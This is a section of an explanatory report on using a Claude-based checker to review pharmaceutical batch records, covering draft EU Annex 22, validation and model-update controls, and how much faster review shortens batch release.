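### Annex 22 in late 2026

The strictest text on AI is *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the GMP guide. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on it in July 2025. The draft covers models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models such as Claude "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Companies could use them for less critical work if a qualified person took responsibility for checking that the output was suitable.

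Companies objected to the ban. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports from an industry conference that many commenters wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use instead of banning a technology outright. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 on what safeguards might make generative AI acceptable. In its workshop notice, *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked experts whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of technical safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

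Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The ban was therefore only a proposal, and the 2011 version of Annex 11 remained in force. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of sending a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. The final version could keep the ban, drop it, or allow some critical uses under conditions.

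The draft might bar the checker, depending on whether record review with Claude counts as a critical use. Enveda could argue that it doesn't, because staff decide on every flag and on the record as a whole. That is a good argument if people also read every page, but a much weaker one if they don't, because a wrong yield that the checker misses could then go unnoticed and the tablets could reach patients.

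### The argument over output that varies

The case for strict limits starts from the purpose of validation, which is to test a system today so that the company can rely on it next month. Drapeau argues that this works only if the system is still sufficiently like the one tested. With a language model, the output varies between runs, the company usually can't inspect the training data, and the supplier may change the model.

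The usual safeguards are also harder to apply to language models. Draft Annex 22 calls for confidence scores and lets a model mark doubtful cases as undecided, but a language model can give a wrong answer with high confidence. The draft also requires companies to record which features of the data led to a decision, but a language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer.

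Human review doesn't always catch the resulting mistakes. Bhandari advised a company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of deviations. Each rating looked reasonable, and quality staff approved it. A later review of several months of ratings showed that the tool had rated all of one site's deviations medium or low, though some should have been high-risk. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site packaged drugs, and the tool gave low scores when it didn't find words such as "sterile".

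Human reviewers vary too. Two may disagree about the same page, and one may be more alert on Monday morning than on Friday afternoon. Drapeau notes that GMP handles this variation through training, procedures, monitoring and a named person who is accountable, and has never required people to behave identically. Köllisch's comparison with visual inspection, in Pharmaceutical Online, supports the same point.

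Drapeau suggests testing the person and the software together, as manufacturers already test operators and process together for sterile filling. In a media fill, operators run the whole process with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug. If microbes grow in the liquid, the process has failed, whether the cause was the room or an operator's technique. A company could similarly give a reviewer a packet with known faults and test whether that person, using a particular version of the checker, produces a good enough list of problems.

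For record review, the reply is mostly right about variation. Identical output can still be wrong, since a fixed model that misreads L.M.'s 16:20 will misread it every time. A company can judge whether the variation is tolerable by measuring how often single runs miss faults. The difficulty of explaining Claude's output also matters less here than elsewhere, because an adjudicator can check a flag against the page without knowing how Claude arrived at it.

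The reply is weaker on changes the supplier makes to the model and on faults the model doesn't flag. A quality unit would normally know if one of its reviewers had been replaced, but it may not know that a model has changed. Drapeau concedes that a human reviewer has to catch failures that may be invisible in the output. These are reasons to control versions and measure how many faults the checker misses before relying on it, but they don't show that a language model should never read a batch record.

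### The checker beside a full human review

In the safer arrangement, people still read every page, and Claude reads every page too. The human reading satisfies section 211.192, so the required review would be complete even if Claude were switched off. This is probably a non-critical use under the draft Annex 22.

The software supports human review, rather than replacing it, only if people keep reading the records properly. Reviewers who expect it to catch mistakes may start to skim, and it would then in effect replace them. The simplest precaution is to have reviewers finish and sign their own list of findings before they see any of the software's flags.

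Validation can be fairly light. The company should confirm that the checker processes every page, can't change the original records, finds a reasonable share of known faults and doesn't overwhelm reviewers with false flags.

If the checker flags a genuine unexplained discrepancy in a finished-drug record, section 211.192 requires the company to investigate, even if it has already distributed the batch. A company that runs the checker on five years of old records, even just to test it, could find many problems it has to investigate. It also can't ignore a flag on a current batch, and an inspector who later finds the same fault will ask why nobody acted on the warning.

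### The checker instead of reading every page

In the second arrangement, people decide whether each AI flag is a real problem and don't otherwise read the packet. Only this arrangement could produce the 89% saving in routine use. Section 211.192 doesn't define "review" as reading every page, so American law doesn't clearly forbid this for a finished drug. But the quality unit would have to show an inspector that its procedure determines whether the manufacturer followed the approved instructions. In Europe, the draft Annex 22 would probably prohibit this arrangement, and Annex 11 already requires evidence that quality assurance hasn't got worse.

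This argument is stronger for a sponsor than for a manufacturer. If the manufacturer's quality unit has read the whole record, the sponsor's checker replaces the second human reading, and at least one person has seen every page. If both companies reviewed only the flags, perhaps using the same model, people might never see a misread filtration time.

The draft Annex 22 includes a useful test that a model must do a job at least as well as whatever did it before. The test would apply formally only to the models the draft allows. However, Drapeau points out that most companies have never measured how many errors their people miss.

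Enveda's reviewers and consultants found 11 of the 18 known issues, or 61%, but with so few issues the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 83%. To be confident that the checker matches the people, a company would want the lower end of the checker's interval to be above 83%. A checker that found 90 of 100 planted errors would narrowly fail, with a lower limit of 82%, even though it may well be better than the people. It makes more sense to give human reviewers the same planted errors and compare the results directly.

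The draft would also require test data that nobody used to develop the model. Drapeau considers this impossible to prove for a model trained on vast amounts of text that the user can't inspect. The problem is smaller for batch records than for published documents, because companies keep their records confidential. Errors planted after a model was trained can't have been in its training data. But Enveda's own packet would be a poor choice of test data if it was used to develop the checker.

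The company would also need to monitor the work over time, as Bhandari's case shows. If the checker raises 30 flags per 1,000 pages for one manufacturer and three per 1,000 for another, the second manufacturer may be more careful, or the checker may be unable to read its forms. Someone could find out by reading 200 of the second manufacturer's pages, which would take about five hours at 41 pages an hour. If problems were as common there as in Enveda's packet, those pages would contain about three.

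If a company tests a model less because a person makes the decision, the draft also requires it to monitor the people as well as the software. Adjudicators would need training, and the company would have to check that they judge flags consistently, for example by occasionally giving two adjudicators the same flags without telling them.

The quality unit could also read the critical steps in full and use flags for the other pages. This suits active ingredients best because Q7 already separates critical steps from the rest. If critical steps made up a fifth of a packet like Enveda's, reading those 212 pages at 41 an hour would add 5.2 hours to the 2.85, for a total of about eight hours, which is still 69% less than 26. Under Q7, qualified staff should review the non-critical steps too, so the company would have to justify relying on the checker for them, but a missed fault there is less likely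 to harm anyone.

### What each arrangement needs

The table lists what a cautious company would do in each case. These steps are inferences from the rules and the drafts, and an inspector might ask for more.

| | Checker beside full human review | Checker instead of reading every page |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Test on a few records with known faults; confirm that the checker processes every page | Test on many planted errors from each manufacturer; compare with people reading the same pages |
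| Records of use | Flags, decisions, reasons and model version | The same, plus proof that the checker processed each page, results of sample readings and checks on adjudicators |
| Model updates | Short retest; human review continues in the meantime | Full retest before use; people read every page until the new version passes |
| Who approves the review | The quality unit, after reading the record | The quality unit, relying on its evidence about the checker |

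The company has to keep Claude's original output because Claude may raise different flags if an auditor runs the review again. Keeping the output matters less for software that always gives the same result, since an auditor can rerun it to see what the reviewers saw. BioPharm International (2026), writing about AI drafts after the Purolea letter, similarly recommends keeping a version history and lasting evidence that someone checked the final document before use.

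### Controlling model updates

Under the draft Annex 22, a company has to assess every change to the model, the system around it or the process it assists, and decide whether to test again. It must fully justify any decision not to retest. A new version of Claude requires this assessment, as do new instructions to the model, a different scanner, or a manufacturer's redesigned form. Any of these could change how the checker reads a page.

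A company can control its own instructions and scanners, but not Anthropic's changes to the model. Drapeau warns that a supplier can alter a model's weights, the hidden instructions that accompany each request, or its safety filters. Köllisch recommends a registry of approved model versions. This is workable because Anthropic sells access to fixed, named versions of its models, but Anthropic eventually retires old versions. The contract should therefore require advance notice of retirement and of any change that could affect the output.

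The company could avoid the problem by running an open model on its own computers, where nobody outside the company could change it. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which MasterControl's researchers used to read scans, is small enough for this. It might not read handwriting as well as Claude, though, and the draft Annex 22 would still exclude it from critical uses because it is a generative model.

Retesting should take much less work than the first validation, because the company already has the pages with planted errors and the results from human reviewers. Ordinary code can match the AI's flags to the planted errors, so people only need to judge the remaining flags. Judging 200 of them at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours. Enveda saved about 23 hours on one packet, so a single review would save more time than the retest would take.

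The new version may also fail. Claude might get better at arithmetic but worse at reading one manufacturer's handwriting, and if Anthropic had already retired the old version, the manufacturer couldn't go back to it. The manufacturer would then need people who can still review a thousand pages by hand.

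## What faster review changes in drug production

Saving 23 hours of staff time on a packet doesn't necessarily let the company release the batch 23 hours sooner, because the laboratory also has to finish its tests, the manufacturer has to answer questions, and somebody has to investigate anything that went wrong. If one of these jobs takes longer than the review, the release date may not change.

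### From the last production step to release

When production ends, samples of the batch go to a quality control laboratory, which measures properties such as purity and strength. Sandle (2022), in *Avoiding Errors with the Batch Release Process*, calls this testing the final safety check. The testing can take weeks. The University of St.Gallen's *QC Lab Benchmarking* (2018), a sample report on 12 laboratories, appears to give a median lead time of 18 days, though some of its numbers may be illustrative.

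Meanwhile, the manufacturer's own quality unit reviews the batch record. Agarwal and colleagues put this at roughly three hours per record, but the figure is hard to trace. Their conference paper attributes it to time-motion studies and cites an article by the "ISPE Metrics Team" in a 2023 issue of *Pharmaceutical Engineering*, the magazine of the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering. An earlier preprint attributes it to "empirical analysis". ISPE (2023) lists articles on continuous manufacturing in that issue, but a search for the cited title finds nothing. Three hours is still plausible, because it would be enough to review 123 pages at 41 pages an hour, the most likely speed of Enveda's reviewers.

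Reading is a small part of the time it takes to review and approve a batch record. Chalk (2012), in *Streamlining Batch Record Review and Approval*, wrote that 30 days was a common lead time before companies streamlined the process, and that the best companies approved more than 90% of batches within a day. Chalk was a director of the BioPhorum Operations Group, an industry association, and the figures are now 14 years old. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, or 168 working hours. If a reviewer spends three of those hours on the record, an 89% cut saves two hours and 40 minutes, or 1.6% of the lead time.

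The rest is waiting, and Chalk gives two main reasons. The more common is that the quality unit can't sign a record until staff have investigated its deviations. At the time, companies typically completed 80% of investigations within eight working days. The other reason is that the people needed for the next task are busy or on a different shift. One of Chalk's remedies was to move the quality team's desks into the production office.

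The sponsor's review comes next, followed by its questions to the manufacturer and any corrections. Enveda published how many hours its reviewers worked but not how many days they had the packet, and there is no good published figure for how long manufacturers take to answer. The final decision should be quick once everything else is ready. Veeva, which sells software for this stage, describes it as bringing together the laboratory results, document review, quality assessment and regulatory compliance check, so the person deciding has to wait for whichever finishes last.

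### How much sooner a batch could be released

If every step waits for the one before it, the effect of faster review is

reduction in total time = 89% × (review time ÷ total time).

The example below uses working days of eight hours and assumes that one person at the sponsor reviews a packet like Enveda's without interruption.

| Step | Time | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 18 days | Apparent median in the St.Gallen report, treated as working days |
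| Manufacturer's own review | 8 days | Assumption |
| Sponsor's review by hand | 3.25 days | 26 hours of work |
| Sponsor's review with the checker | 0.36 days | 2.85 hours, including adjudication |
| Questions and corrections | 5 days | Assumption |
| Final decision | 1 day | Assumption |

Suppose the manufacturer reviews the record while the laboratory works, but sends nothing to the sponsor until the test results are in. The sponsor's review is then on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines the finishing date. The total is 18 + 3.25 + 5 + 1 = 27.25 days, of which the review is 11.9%. The checker shortens the total by

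0.89 × 11.9% = 10.6%, or 2.9 days.

If the manufacturer sends the record on day 8, as soon as it finishes its own review, the company releases the batch on day 19 with or without the checker, because the laboratory does not finish until day 18. When the sponsor reads the record by hand, it finishes on day 11.25 and has its answers on day 16.25. With the checker, the answers arrive on day 13.4.

The checker can help even in this second case if it reveals a serious problem earlier. If the sponsor's review leads to an eight-day investigation instead of five days of questions, the manual route ends after the laboratory tests do, but the checker's route doesn't.

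| | Record sent after the tests | Record sent on day 8 | Record sent on day 8, with an eight-day investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release after review by hand | Day 27.3 | Day 19 | Day 20.3 |
| Release after review with the checker | Day 24.4 | Day 19 | Day 19 |
| Days saved | 2.9 | 0 | 1.3 |

Sending the record earlier saves 8.25 days without any AI, almost three times as much as the checker saves in the first column. Before considering software, a sponsor in a hurry should probably ask its manufacturer to send the record ahead of the test results.

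The 2.9-day figure is also based on a single reviewer. If four people share the packet, the checker brings release forward by less than half a day.

Faster reading can save more than the formula suggests if records queue for a busy reviewer. Under a standard queueing model, in which records arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is the review time multiplied by the share of time the reviewer is busy and divided by the share they are free. For three-hour records and a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time, that is

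3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 27 hours.

If each review takes 20 minutes instead, the same reviewer is busy only about 10% of the time and the average wait falls to two minutes. The wait stays that short only if the company leaves the reviewer with spare time. If it gives them nine times as many records, they are busy 90% of the time again and the average wait rises to three hours, still well below the original 27.

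### A few large packets or many similar records

A small developer might receive four packets like Enveda's in a year. Reviewing them would take 104 hours by hand and 11.4 with the checker, so the company would save about 93 hours, or a little over two working weeks. That would help a company where manufacturing chemists do the paperwork, but it is far less than a full-time job. The savings would also start late. PwC's guide *Smarter, safer, faster* recommends comparing an AI tool's output with manual review before relying on it. If the developer did both for its first three packets, each would take almost 29 hours instead of 26, and the company would save no time for most of the year.

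Earlier release may not matter much to such a company either. If the trial's clinics are still recruiting, the tablets will just wait in a different warehouse. Earlier release matters when patients are due for their next supply and the previous batch is running out.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a mid-size commercial plant that makes 100 batches a month, or 1,200 a year. At three hours per record, review takes 3,600 hours a year, roughly two full-time jobs. If Enveda's 89% reduction carried over, the plant would save about 3,200 of those hours. Each record would then take 20 minutes, enough to assess four flags at five minutes each. If the checker raised ten flags per record, assessing them would take 50 minutes and the saving would fall to 72%.

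The plant fills in the same forms every day, so it has much more reason to refine the checker than a developer that sees a given form twice a year and would hardly notice a recurring false flag. At five minutes per record, one such flag would take up 100 hours over 1,200 records. If removing it took a day, the plant would recover that time within weeks.

The plant also has finished stock waiting for release. At 100 batches a month, a 30-day wait means about 100 batches in storage, and a one-day wait means about three. Cutting only the reading time, by two hours and 40 minutes per record, would remove fewer than two batches, so the plant has to shorten the rest of the wait to clear most of the stock.

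Software companies' estimates of the financial benefit need care for the same reason. De Lorenzo's *Manufacturers can streamline and speed the batch release process* cites a study by the software company SAP in which shorter order fulfilment times cut the cost of holding stock by up to 25%. That saving comes from shorter waiting, whatever causes it. The study also found that cutting quality costs by 5% saves an average of $5 million a year at a company with operating expenses of $80–100 million. But 5% of those expenses is only $4–5 million, so the claim holds only if practically all of them are quality costs.

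### Electronic records and review by exception

Many plants can avoid most of the reading without a language model by using electronic batch records. Operators type their entries into a computer, or the balance and thermometer send readings to it directly. According to eLeaP's *Electronic Batch Record System*, a vendor's guide, the software flags an out-of-range entry as the operator makes it, rather than leaving it for a reviewer to find days later.

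This also makes review by exception possible, in which people read only the entries that fail the software's checks. *Electronic Batch Record Drafting and Auto Reconciliation AI for Pharma Plants* (Yamal, 2026) repeats an estimate by the consultancy EY that this can cut a 150-page review to about three pages. The article is on the site of iFactory, which sells such a system. iFactory's *Batch Record Review by Exception* also reports that review takes four to 12 hours per batch instead of three to seven business days, but this is a sales comparison that doesn't name a plant or give the number of batches.

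A good electronic system would have dealt with all three faults in the invented record. It would have required a second signature before moving past page 9, started a 24-hour timer when filtration ended, and calculated the yield itself, showing K.R. 85.0% with a warning beside it.

A language model therefore has much less time to save in such a plant. The exceptions are already flagged, and the remaining work is mostly judging them, which a person would still have to do even with the model checking the record. If the exceptions in a record take half an hour to settle, an 89% cut would save only about 27 minutes.

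Language models are more useful for the parts of a record that don't fit into fields with limits. An operator may write in a comment box that the pump "sounded rough, restarted twice" while every reading stays in range. A supplier's certificate may arrive as a PDF with a test method that differs from the approved one. Rules written in advance would miss both unless somebody had thought of them. SAP already sells a feature for such attachments. *Analyze the documents attached to custom release checks* describes how generative AI reads the documents and proposes a result, and the Qualified Person, who certifies batches in Europe, decides. SAP says the feature saves a "significant amount of time" but gives no measurement.

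Sponsors have a stronger case for using the checker, because electronic record systems help most inside the plant that installed them, and the plant's clients may still receive PDFs. A small developer can't make its contract manufacturers replace their systems, but it can run a checker on the records they send.

### What other companies have measured

Enveda's test was small, but the published results for other AI tools in batch review are even less detailed. Teradata's *AI document intelligence eliminates manufacturing bottlenecks* describes a system with a similar purpose to Enveda's. It runs open-source language models on local computers to read handwritten and mixed-format records. Teradata, the vendor, says that batch record review went "from hours to minutes" and that product release became materially faster. It gives no page count or error rate, so readers can't tell whether the minutes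 include a person checking the output.

APR (2022) describes an older but larger saving at a large manufacturer, where a batch review that took five people 40 hours now takes one person one minute with "intelligent digital tools". The saving was 99.96% if the five people worked 40 hours in total, or 99.99% if they worked 40 hours each. A person can't do much more in one minute than read a result and approve it. The example probably involves structured electronic data, which makes it a poor guide to reading scans. SAP probably wrote the APR article, because it presents the $5 million estimate from SAP's study as its own calculation.

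The contract manufacturer FUJIFILM Biotechnologies is using AI on a different part of the delay, the investigation of deviations. Health Data Management's *Fujifilm uses AI to help investigate manufacturing deviations* (2026) reports on a talk by Mike Tomasco, the company's chief digital and information officer. The software helps staff write more consistent deviation reports, searches about 20 years of past cases, and suggests possible causes. Staff then check the evidence and close the case.

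Tomasco gave no measured saving or error rate, but in the example above, AI would only need to shorten an eight-day investigation by 36% to save the same 2.9 days as the checker. If Chalk was right that investigations are the usual reason records wait, they are also on the critical path more often than reading is.

A bad suggestion could use up the time saved. Health Data Management notes that a model might rank a similar-looking event above one with a more relevant cause. Suppose the yield in the invented record was low because product stuck in the filter, but the software's closest match was an old case of impure starting material. The team might spend three days retesting the starting material first.

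### Where the saved hours go

Enveda's manufacturing chemists could most obviously use the saved time for chemistry, which paperwork was keeping them from. At four packets a year, the checker would save about 5% of one person's working year, so it is unlikely to reduce the number of people Enveda needs.

A growing plant could review more batches with the same team. Agarwal and colleagues cite an economic model in which a site that expands from 50 to 200 batches a month needs four times the documentation staff. At three hours per record, review would rise from 150 to 600 hours a month. An 89% cut would reduce that to 66 hours, less than half of what the site needed before it expanded. Teradata advertises that its client can now expand quality operations without adding staff.

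A plant that isn't growing might cut jobs instead. In the example of 1,200 records a year, the saved hours add up to 1.8 full-time positions. But the people who review records usually also investigate deviations and answer clients' questions, so cutting those positions could slow investigations. The plant might then release batches later than before, even with faster reviews.

Manufacturers may benefit most from the saved hours if they use them to check records earlier. Chalk recommended that staff review and correct a record on the same shift, together with the operators who did the work. Few plants can spare a reviewer for three hours at the end of every shift, but 20 minutes is more feasible. In the invented record, somebody could have asked L.M. about the missing signature on the evening of 3 March, when L.M. would still have remembered whether anyone witnessed the weighing. Early review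 would have helped even more with the low yield, because the operators could have looked for the missing product in the filter on the day of the weighing. Three weeks later, they would have cleaned the filter several times, and the investigator could only have guessed whether the product had been there.

Contract manufacturers may get more work from their clients' checkers before they get any benefit. If the manufacturer took two hours to look up and answer each of the seven additional issues in Enveda's packet, it would spend 14 hours, while Enveda saved 23. A client that forwarded flags without first checking whether they were real issues would create far more work. A manufacturer with 30 such clients would reasonably want to charge for the answers or limit the number of questions.

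The two companies should settle this in their quality agreement, the contract that divides quality duties between them. The US Food and Drug Administration advises that these agreements lay out how the parties report, investigate, document and resolve deviations, according to Health Data Management. The companies could add a deadline for answers and require a person at the sponsor to confirm every flag before sending it.

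### What the public code makes possible

Health Data Management reports that Wee said Enveda shared the checker because other teams face many of the same labour-intensive reviews. The code is most useful to companies that would save too few hours to justify building their own. If it cut setup from 200 hours to 60, a drug developer with four packets a year would recover the setup time in about eight months instead of more than two years, not counting the packets reviewed both by hand and with the checker at the start. The developer would still have to pay for Claude, supply its own procedures, and find someone to maintain the software.

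A contract manufacturer could run the same checker before sending a packet and fix the faults its clients would otherwise find. It would probably need each client's permission, because the records describe the client's process and Claude runs on outside computers. A manufacturer that couldn't get permission might adapt the code to a local model, the kind Teradata uses in its system.

Other companies could also use the code to test whether Enveda's result holds elsewhere. They can't repeat the original test without the 1,061 pages, which contain confidential details of how Enveda's drug is made. But they can run the checker on their own packets and publish the page count, the hours, the number of rejected flags and the faults it missed, without revealing anything about their drugs.
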